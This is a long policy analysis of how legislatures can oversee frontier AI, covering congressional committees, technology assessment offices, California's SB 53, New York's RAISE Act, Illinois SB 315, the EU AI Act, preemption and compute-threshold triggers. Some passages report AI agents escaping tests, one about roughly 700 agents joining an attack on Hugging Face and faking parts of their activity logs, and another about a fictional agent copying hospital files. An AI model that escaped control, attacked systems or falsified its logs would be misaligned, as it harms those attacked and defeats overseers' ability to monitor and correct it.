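AI falls under many committees. Suppose CAISI found that a new model could plan an attack on the power grid. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees CAISI, while other committees cover the National Security Agency, domestic cyber defence and the grid. Each might hold a hearing, but none would have to follow the case from CAISI's test to the government's response.

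Several Democrats want a new committee on AI. On 29 September, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee because he thought Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep pace with the technology (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). In the House, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu were already leading a push for a select committee with subpoena power.

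The idea then became part of a leadership contest. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, rivals for the post of Senate majority leader, suggesting a select committee with "the power and resources" to help the Senate keep up. The Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) that by the next day Senate Democrats were debating how best to establish guardrails quickly. Van Hollen replied with a plan for stronger oversight by existing committees and a bipartisan joint committee to examine AI's challenges and help develop legislation. Schumer's spokesperson answered that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January, Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*.

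In the US Congress, the three kinds of committee differ mainly in who sets their powers and whether they can report bills, meaning send them to the full chamber for a vote. (In Westminster, "select committee" is the name for the permanent committees that scrutinise departments.)

| | Standing committee | Select committee | Joint committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Set by the chamber's rules, by subject | Set by the resolution that creates it | Set by both chambers |
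| Power to report bills | Yes | Only if the resolution grants it | Rare |
| Staff | Permanent, spread over many subjects | New, can specialise in AI | New, can serve both chambers |
| Lifespan | Permanent | Often temporary, sometimes made permanent | Until its term ends or Congress abolishes it |
| Who must agree to create an AI version | Nobody, if existing committees do the work | One chamber | Both chambers |

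A select committee's powers depend more on its founding resolution than on its name. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, became permanent and can issue subpoenas and report bills. The House Select Committee on the Climate Crisis, which ran from 2019 to 2022, could do neither. In his letter, Hickenlooper says an AI committee could complement the work of existing committees, but he does not otherwise specify its jurisdiction.

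Members of those existing committees are the most obvious opponents. LaCasse notes that House organisers may struggle to win over Democrats whose committees already oversee AI. Part of their opposition is about protecting their jurisdiction, but a new committee could also delay legislation if two chairs claimed the same bill. A new committee also would not give a bill more votes. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that in September, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said his committee was "working hard" on a possible AI bill and that the question was whether the parties could agree. No bill then had enough support to pass.

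A specialist committee can also come to promote the technology it oversees. From 1946 to 1977, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could report bills to both chambers of Congress, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Its members became experts, but many also became promoters of nuclear power. Because other committees had little say, few people in Congress were in a position to challenge them. Congress eventually divided the joint committee's work among other committees.

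A select committee with subpoena power and technical staff, but without exclusive jurisdiction over AI bills, looks like the best first step. One chamber can create it without the president's consent, and the Commerce Committee would still handle its own legislation. But it would need Republican members who wanted it to work. Hickenlooper told his party's leaders that a committee would help position Democrats "as the party Americans trust", which gives Republicans little reason to take part.

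### The closed forums of 2023

In 2023, Schumer, then Senate majority leader, organised nine private "AI Insight Forums" to educate senators about AI, at which they heard from technology executives and others. Kiowa County Press reported that he wanted Congress to move quickly but get the rules right, and that he warned that with too much delay "the horse is out of the barn". After one forum, Senator Michael Bennet called for a new independent agency to regulate AI and social media.

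The roadmap that followed in May 2024 left most of the work to existing committees. It recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and safeguards for it, according to DRG News (2024).

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected to the Senate's closed-door format in 2023. As the leadership contest began, the group's Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg criticized it again in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). They complain that neither the press nor the public could check what executives told senators, and that the Senate never released a comprehensive record. They point out that the 9/11 Commission held public hearings on national security matters. In their view, the secrecy contributed to the failure of several bipartisan AI bills, because the public had little understanding of the proposals or of the need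 to act.

Critics of closed meetings are right that the lack of a public record weakens oversight. If an executive told senators in 2023 that a risk was under control, nobody can now hold the company to it. The argument that closed meetings contributed to the bills' failure is weaker. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations, and public alarm about AI in 2026 did not produce a law before the midterms either. Supporters of strict rules also use closed meetings. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, planned a closed briefing for lawmakers with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others. A sensible rule would be to hold hearings in public by default, close them only for security or trade secrets, and publish a summary of any closed session.

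### In-house expertise

Subpoenaed test results are of little use to a committee that can't interpret them. The agency's experts can help, but the committee is supposed to oversee them too, and company experts have an obvious conflict of interest. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD) therefore includes in-house expertise in its list of what parliaments need for AI governance.

Congress once had considerable in-house technical expertise in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. The OTA produced about 750 studies on subjects from missile defence to polygraph tests. Its board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided whether to approve studies that committees requested. For each approved study, staff assembled a panel of outside experts and interested groups, did the research, sent drafts out for review, and set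 out policy options without recommending one.

In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that President Reagan's government was asking Congress to fund. Nobody could test the system's software under real conditions, and OTA's analysts concluded that there was a significant probability of catastrophic failure the first time anyone used it in a war. The study shows what an office like OTA could add, since few legislators could have worked this out from official testimony.

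Congress ended funding for its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. The Republican majority elected the year before wanted to shrink government, starting with Congress itself. OTA cost about $22 million a year, more than twice the current budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), even before adjusting for inflation. Its critics thought that other bodies duplicated its work and that its studies, which often took more than a year, came too late to influence votes. Some conservatives also considered it biased, partly because of its work on missile defence.

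No single body replaced the Office of Technology Assessment. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and summarises existing knowledge. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor, began doing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019. GAO has covered AI, but the team has no board of legislators from both parties and chambers to choose its subjects.

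Van Hollen's plan would re-establish the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), independent of the executive branch. This would be easier than creating a new agency, because Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, which also lets its board issue subpoenas. But OTA's old way of working would be too slow for AI. If METR's trend continues, the length of tasks that models can complete would double six or seven times during a two-year study.

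Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) works faster. It began in 1989 with outside funding, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. Its staff and visiting doctoral students interview experts and write externally reviewed briefings, typically about four pages long. A board that includes MPs, peers and outside scientists oversees the work. A committee can use a briefing to decide what to ask next week, but not as a substitute for a long investigation, and POST doesn't test models. A revived OTA could do both kinds of work, producing mostly short briefings and a few long studies of questions that change slowly, such as how far any test can rule out loss of control.

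### Citizens' assemblies

Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, but they have no special authority on how much of that risk a society should accept for the sake of better medicine. A citizens' assembly can give legislators a considered view on such questions. Its members hear evidence and argue with each other before they decide, whereas an opinion poll mostly records first reactions.

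Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI while it chaired the Council of the European Union in 2024. Organisers drew 60 residents by lot, which brought in people unlikely to answer a government consultation. The group met over three weekends between February and April. Members heard from specialists, discussed AI's effects on areas such as work and public services, and drafted their own messages on how Europe should handle it.

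The panel's weaknesses were its timing and mandate. EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could not change the main law on its subject. The government had convened it, and no parliament had to vote on its conclusions.

The Brussels regional parliament addresses the second problem with deliberative committees. Each brings together 15 members of parliament and 45 residents chosen by lot, and the parliament must later report on what it did with their recommendations. It used the format in 2021 for the rollout of 5G mobile networks. Before drafting an AI law, a parliament could convene a similar committee on a narrow question, such as when a government should be able to delay a release. Whoever chooses the question and the expert witnesses has a lot of influence over the result, so both choices should be public and involve more than one party.

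### Six oversight bodies and secret operations

Legislatures oversee spies and soldiers, so they have decades of experience with people who have good reasons to keep secrets. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (October 2026) asked in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* whether six legislative oversight bodies could review a decision to use an autonomous cyber weapon. They concluded that no domestic legislature had ever reviewed such a decision before the weapon acted.

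Malik and colleagues propose requiring governments to notify a designated oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an offensive system that can start cyber operations without human approval of each one, and that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that officials had established who was responsible and had assessed proportionality, and it would identify the targets and foreseeable side effects. The body could then question the technical staff who did the review, in closed session, and publish a redacted summary. Malik and colleagues reason that a false written notice is easy to write, but that several reviewers would find it hard to keep a false story consistent under questioning. They know of no direct test of this idea.

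Each of the six bodies was scored on its legal access to classified material, power to compel evidence, closed sessions, public findings, and mandate over AI or cyber operations. Five had at least some legal claim to classified material and could meet in closed session, but the results are less encouraging for oversight of a particular operation that is still running.

| Body | Legal access to classified material | Power to compel evidence | Obstacle to reviewing a current operation |
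|---|---|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | Yes | The prime minister must agree that the operation is no longer running |
| US intelligence committees | Yes | Yes | None for covert action, but military cyber operations follow other rules |
| Indian defence committee | No | No | It has no right to operational briefings |
| German parliamentary control panel | The government must inform it but may refuse | No | Its remit excludes the armed forces' cyber units |
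| French parliamentary delegation on intelligence | Yes | Limited | The law excludes current operations and the instructions for them |
| Australian intelligence committee | Yes | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, past, present or planned |

At most one of the six, the pair of US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive the proposed notice today. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which governments accepted committees with access to secrets in return for a promise not to second-guess operations in progress. The same statute often contains both the access and the promise.

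Even the American exception is partial. The intelligence committees receive notice of covert action, but the defence committees learn about military cyber operations in a quarterly briefing. By contrast, the Pentagon must tell Congress within 48 hours about a sensitive military operation, such as one to kill or capture a particular person. Malik and colleagues would set a similar deadline for reporting each autonomous cyber deployment. Their model for handling secrecy is Canada, where a minister can block a review of an ongoing operation as injurious to national security but must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends.

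The researchers based the scores on their own reading of the statutes. As a check, they had three instances of a language model score the same bodies. The instances matched the original scores exactly in only 53% of cases and tended to be stricter, but all three agreed that only the American committees could clearly receive a notice about a current operation. This check provides weaker evidence than a second human expert would. The main finding depends less on the scores than on a few explicit legal exclusions, which anyone can look up.

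### Secrets held by AI companies

The comparison concerns military and cyber operations by states, so it does not apply directly to a developer's unreleased model. Australian law bars the country's intelligence committee from examining current operations, but no similar law prevents a congressional committee from examining a company's current training run, and a committee with subpoena power could already ask about one.

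CAISI and AISI depend on developers' consent for access to models, so the trade-off between scrutiny and access reappears for them. If legislators demanded the two bodies' test results and publicly criticised release decisions, developers might stop sharing models.

It also applies when the government itself makes AI information secret, as it has with the June order's test for covered frontier models and some of CAISI's evaluations. Most legislators will never see that work. Roll Call reported that Representative Lori Trahan gave this as a reason for placing AI safety in the Commerce Department, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

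The 72-hour notice could be adapted to companies. A developer can use a powerful new model to run its own AI research for months before any release without having to tell anyone outside the company. A law could require the developer to notify a small, designated group of legislators and their technical staff within 72 hours, and to let them interview the engineers who assessed the risks. As in the Canadian model, a developer with a good reason for delaying the interviews, such as a security hole it was still fixing, could ask for a postponement in writing.

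Malik and colleagues point out that if the duty applied only after an official finding, a government could avoid it by never making the finding. A developer could likewise avoid a duty to report "dangerous" models by not classifying any model as dangerous. The requirement to give notice should therefore depend on something the company can't easily redefine, such as the start of internal use of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute.

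Companies would worry about leaks, with some justification. Details of an unreleased model could be worth billions of dollars to a rival, and the US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they reveal in a floor speech. A small group, secure premises and a ban on trading AI shares would reduce the risk without removing it.

It is less certain that legislators would read the notices. Malik and colleagues draw on a distinction in political science between "police patrols", in which legislators look for problems, and "fire alarms", in which they wait for someone else to raise one. Legislators tend to prefer alarms because patrols take a lot of work and earn little credit. Congress mostly followed that pattern in 2026. It reacted to the Hugging Face intrusion and to Coxon's resignation. In late November, leading Democrats demanded new restrictions after press reports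 of internal safety alarms at AI companies, according to Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. A dated notice would give legislators an alarm that does not depend on a leak or an accident, but committee staff would still have to do the interviews.

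## Guardrails, the duties that apply all the time

A guardrail binds a company whether or not an official has found a danger or declared an emergency. A duty that requires action only at certain moments, such as a release or an accident, is still a guardrail, because the company knows in advance what it must do and the rules don't change when the moment comes.

American drinking water law imposes three kinds of duty on water utilities. They must give customers a yearly report on what is in the water (disclosure), sample the water on a schedule with approved methods (process), and keep arsenic at or below 10 parts per billion (outcome). A utility that took every sample and published every result would still break the law if its arsenic level stayed at 15 parts per billion.

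AI laws consist almost entirely of disclosure and process duties. A limit on outcomes might prohibit releasing any model that raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus above a certain figure, but nobody can yet measure that effect well enough to fine a company over it. Without outcome limits, a developer can obey the law in full and still release a dangerous model.

### Who writes the safety standard

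The most important choice is whether a company must follow a safety standard it writes itself or one the government sets.

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and lets large AI developers set their own safety standards. The text in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework on ten topics, including how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Analysts for the California Assembly wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

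The approach came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom summed it up as "trust but verify". The best argument for it is that companies know the most about their models and can revise a framework in weeks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The law also makes published promises enforceable, unlike most of the promises companies made in 2023 and 2024.

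Enforcing developers' own safety promises gives them an incentive to keep those promises vague. Suppose one developer promises that two outside laboratories will test every model for help with pathogens before release, and another promises to "consider external input where appropriate". If each skips a test, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, so a careful lawyer would advise both to make the second promise. Many frameworks were already that vague when Stelling and colleagues scored them in 2025, before such promises were enforceable in California.

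A government standard treats competitors alike and makes a breach easier to prove, but it can be wrong, and a legislature may take years to correct it. California has still moved toward setting such standards. In November 2026, fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, his office announced recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) under which the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards. The recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, a rare limit on outcomes. They are not binding until the legislature acts.

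Governments can combine the two approaches. An American airline writes its own maintenance programme, but the FAA has to approve it. For AI, a government could set the minimum that every framework must contain, such as outside testing for biological risks, and leave each company to work out the rest.

### Four laws compared

Three American states and the European Union have enacted guardrails for frontier developers. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

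| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Training compute (operations) | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁵ |
| Yearly revenue for the main duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | No minimum |
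| Main duties | Safety framework, transparency reports | Same as California | Same, plus a yearly independent audit | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure models |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
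| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | Attorney General | EU AI Office |

California's definition of catastrophic risk, as listed on Counsel Stack, requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition would not cover a model that gradually helped thousands of separate fraudsters.

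New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. In her memorandum, as reported in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amended act requires frameworks and transparency reports identical to California's.

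New York's law differs from California's mainly in who enforces it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office with rulemaking authority inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office can fill in details without another statute, so New York could move towards a government-set standard faster than California.

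Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the state senate passed it 52 to 5. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. An auditor can catch a company that breaks its promises, but if companies write their own standards, the auditor may have to give a clean report to one that promised very little.

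**The European Union.** The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it exceeds a compute threshold, which is a tenth of the American one. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception. It must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate the systemic risks; protect the model against theft; and report serious incidents. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

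A code of practice from July 2025 supplies much of the detail. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code or by another adequate means. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under the code, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms.

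European and American companies therefore also write their own frameworks under the Act, but the AI Office can judge whether the measures in them are good enough and order better ones, which no official in California can do.

### A developer under SB 53

Larkspur, a fictional company in San Jose, trains a model on text with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Neither stage alone reaches the 10²⁶ threshold, but the law counts their total, 1.2 × 10²⁶, so Larkspur has a frontier model. Larkspur earned $450 million last year and its sister company earned $100 million. The law also adds these amounts together, which makes Larkspur a large frontier developer.

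If the two companies had earned only $400 million, Larkspur would still have had to publish a short transparency report and report serious incidents. But the penalties in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* apply only to large developers, so Larkspur could have ignored both duties without risking a fine under SB 53.

In January, Larkspur publishes its framework, which lists five steps in making a dangerous virus. Larkspur promises that two outside laboratories will test any model that can guide a novice through four of them. State officials may think three steps would be a safer threshold, but they can't reject the framework. They can act if Larkspur publishes nothing or leaves out a required topic.

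In March, Larkspur decides its threshold is too strict and raises it to all five steps. It has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The state can't refuse this change either, but the public can read the justification and dispute it. xAI had no such duty to publish when it dropped its thresholds in August 2025.

By June, a new model can guide a novice through all five steps. Only one laboratory has time to test it, and Larkspur releases it anyway. The transparency report must summarise the risk assessment and the outsiders' part in it. Larkspur documents its own breach if it admits that only one laboratory took part, and commits a separate violation by making a false statement if it claims two. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which Larkspur and its sister company earn in about 16 hours, but cannot use SB 53 to take the model off the market.

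The state might never find out about a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Suspicion can still lead to formal action. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in August 2026 and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

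SB 53 protects fewer whistleblowers than its reputation suggests. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The law's protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A Larkspur sales engineer who noticed the missing laboratory would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

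Larkspur uses a stronger, unreleased model for its own research. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The office must keep the summary confidential, and the public can't obtain it under the state's records law. SB 53 gives officials no power to make Larkspur stop using the model, even if the summary alarms them.

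In October, one of Larkspur's agents escapes from a test and copies files from a hospital's server. Nobody is hurt. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require actual harm:

- Someone steals or tampers with the model's parameters, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
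- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Larkspur's lawyers decide that the agent exploited a software flaw without deceiving anyone, so the company reports nothing. If the break-in had delayed a patient's treatment and injured her, Larkspur would have had 15 days to report it. It would have had 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if anyone had still been in imminent danger.

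According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, the reporting form must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Starting in January 2027, the office must also produce a yearly summary of anonymised and aggregated information, from which readers might learn little more than that an incident happened in California.

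### The first year of SB 53

The Hugging Face intrusion tested the reporting rule seven months after it took effect. About 1,200 OpenAI agents found the unsanctioned message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

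Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the legal research institute LawAI, had reached a more cautious answer in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They checked the intrusion against each part of the definition and found that only the deception category could apply, since nobody was injured. The exception for tests designed to elicit such behavior probably didn't excuse OpenAI, because the test had not been designed to elicit an attack on a real company. But they could not tell from public information whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and they doubted that the breach showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

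More evidence on the first doubt came in late August, when METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a good deal like deception. Reasonable lawyers could still disagree about the second doubt. The same problem will arise in New York and Illinois, because all three states define the term identically.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair point, since officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may miss the serious one. But a report under SB 53 can be a few sentences long. Arnold and Llerena argue that when reports are this easy to write, the law can require many more of them and reserve narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures. They would require reports of events likely to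 change the government's view of the risks, such as unexpected capabilities or failed security measures, even if no one is hurt. They also want officials to have the power to investigate, because nobody can list all the right questions before an incident.

Some Californians think the state missed its chance in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the intrusion. It might have, but the bill never became law, so nobody can check how regulators would have applied it.

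*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, is the most detailed study of how to carry out SB 53. It treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait, so a law that gets information out of companies makes the next law better. On this view, the state's early decisions on which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in frameworks and which incident reports to examine first will shape the results for years. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but conclude that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents and a way to address recursive self-improvement.

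Several contributors have inside knowledge of the subject and also some stake in the law's reputation. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project now works at OpenAI. Their standard is still a good one for judging the law, and the first year looks poor by it. The law is meant to gather evidence, but as the state read it, it did not require a report on the most informative incident of the year.

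California's government responded quickly. In September, its *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave an agency until 16 November to advise on verified safety frameworks, auditors inside the laboratories and a wider definition of reportable incidents. The November recommendations came two days after that deadline. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI had itself asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53.

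### Preemption and the federal floor

Congress could preempt, or override, all three state laws, or it could set a floor, a federal minimum that leaves states free to be stricter. If a federal floor gave developers 30 days to report an incident, a developer in California would still have to meet the state's 15-day deadline. If the federal statute instead preempted state reporting rules, the developer could take the full 30 days. Congress could also preempt state laws without replacing them, as a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws would largely have done. The Senate rejected that ban 99 to 1 in July 2025.

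President Trump then tried an executive order in December 2025. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered burdensome, and agencies to look for ways to withhold some federal money from states that kept those laws. He also called for a legislative proposal for a national framework.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, and there is no federal statute on frontier models for SB 53 to conflict with. The constitutional argument is that one state may not unduly burden commerce between states. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were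 in other states. The threat of lawsuits and lost money may have discouraged some legislators, but it didn't stop New York or Illinois. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of the order, as National Law Review noted, and Illinois acted seven months later.

The next attempt at preemption was a draft of the Great American AI Act, released on 4 June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. For three years after enactment, it would preempt state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In return, it would write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*,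 2026).

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody has formally introduced the draft and that it could conflict with California's proposed rules on testing and controlling AI development. The three-year limit is the draft's most sensible feature, because states would recover their powers without another vote in Congress. But if METR's trend continues, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about a thousandfold before California could act again.

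By the end of November, Congress was considering a minimum standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, was leading the industry's campaign for a single rulebook after technology companies lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut.

The argument for one national rule is stronger than complaints about paperwork suggest. Developers release the same model everywhere, so they tend to follow the strictest state's rules nationwide. About a fifth of Americans live in California, New York and Illinois. The rest can't vote for the legislators whose rules govern the models they use and whose mistakes would affect them too. States are also poorly placed to judge some of the risks. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to lead where national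 security is at stake, because states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy.

Lawyers disagree about how much the three state laws conflict. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes "essentially a national framework". The texts mostly support the second description, because their definitions, thresholds and frameworks are nearly the same. California and New York can also accept an equivalent federal rule for incident reporting, so a developer could satisfy both states by following that rule. The laws could still diverge, because New York's new office will write rules and California may set standards of its own.

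State experiments have already produced useful information. California's first year showed that its definition of an incident was too narrow, and Illinois will show from 2028 whether there are enough competent auditors. If Congress had copied SB 53 into a preemptive federal statute in January 2026, that narrow definition would now apply nationwide, and only Congress could fix it. States have also acted while Congress has not, and the federal power to legislate doesn't protect people in Texas either unless Congress uses it.

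A floor therefore looks better, at least until federal duties work well enough to replace the state ones. Congress could still remove most of the duplication with much narrower preemption. It could create one incident form, filed once with a federal agency that passes it to the states, and bar states from demanding the same facts in another format. States would remain free to ask for more facts, require audits or set stricter standards.

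## Triggers, the conditions that set off a review or a restriction

Guardrails apply all the time, so legislators usually keep them light enough for companies to tolerate when nothing is wrong. Pausing a release or halting training would be too burdensome as a permanent rule. A trigger lets legislators reserve such measures for specified conditions and agree on those conditions before anyone knows which company they will affect.

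A complete trigger has six parts. Suppose a legislature worries about models that could attack a power grid:

1. What is measured: how often the model takes control of a simulated grid without human help.
2. The threshold: three successes in ten attempts.
3. Who decides: the head of the government's testing body.
4. What follows: the developer may not release the model.
5. By when: the head decides within ten days of the test, and the hold starts the same day.
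6. How it ends: a second team repeats the test and finds that the developer's fixes work, or 60 days pass without a court extending the hold.

If the law leaves out part of a trigger, people will argue about that part during an emergency, when billions of dollars depend on the answer.

Most proposals for AI use one of six measurements.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a company could game it |
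|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large training runs, before they start | Smaller models that better methods have made just as capable | Train just below the threshold |
| Tested capability | Dangerous skills that experts know how to test | Skills nobody thought to test | Hold back relevant training or tools until after the test |
| Incidents | Failures nobody predicted | Dangers that have not yet caused an incident | Classify the event as minor |
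| Expected harm | Unlikely but enormous dangers | Dangers the forecaster can't imagine | Choose optimistic probabilities |
| Rate of progress | Sudden acceleration, whatever its cause | A dangerous model that arrives at the usual pace | Choose a measure that shows little change |
| The calendar | Neglect and outdated rules | Anything urgent between two dates | Release just before the date |

### Training compute

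Governments use compute as a proxy for what a model can do because developers often learn its abilities only after training it, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use in advance because they have to secure the chips and electricity. Compute also gives some indication of ability. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple formula could predict benchmark accuracy from the training budget, as long as the ratio of training text to model size stayed fixed.

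A standard estimate needs only two numbers:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments that the model reads. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

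A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the threshold in the three American state laws. With 16 trillion tokens it would need 0.96 × 10²⁶ and fall below the threshold, though nobody would expect it to be noticeably safer. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation should count only those. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total would drop to about 1.02 × 10²⁵.

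The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers have to add separately. It also leaves out the compute a model uses after training, when it works through a problem at length before answering. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute.

Compute thresholds become outdated as training methods improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 review, collects three estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. At threefold, a model that takes 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 3.4 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A developer could then match today's frontier with a ninth of the compute, far below the American threshold.

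Cheaper chips create pressure to raise thresholds, because a growing number of ordinary companies can afford to cross a fixed one. Belfield expected thresholds to rise over time so that they would apply to only a few systems. The right direction depends on whether legislators want to cover the most advanced models of the day or every model above a certain level of danger.

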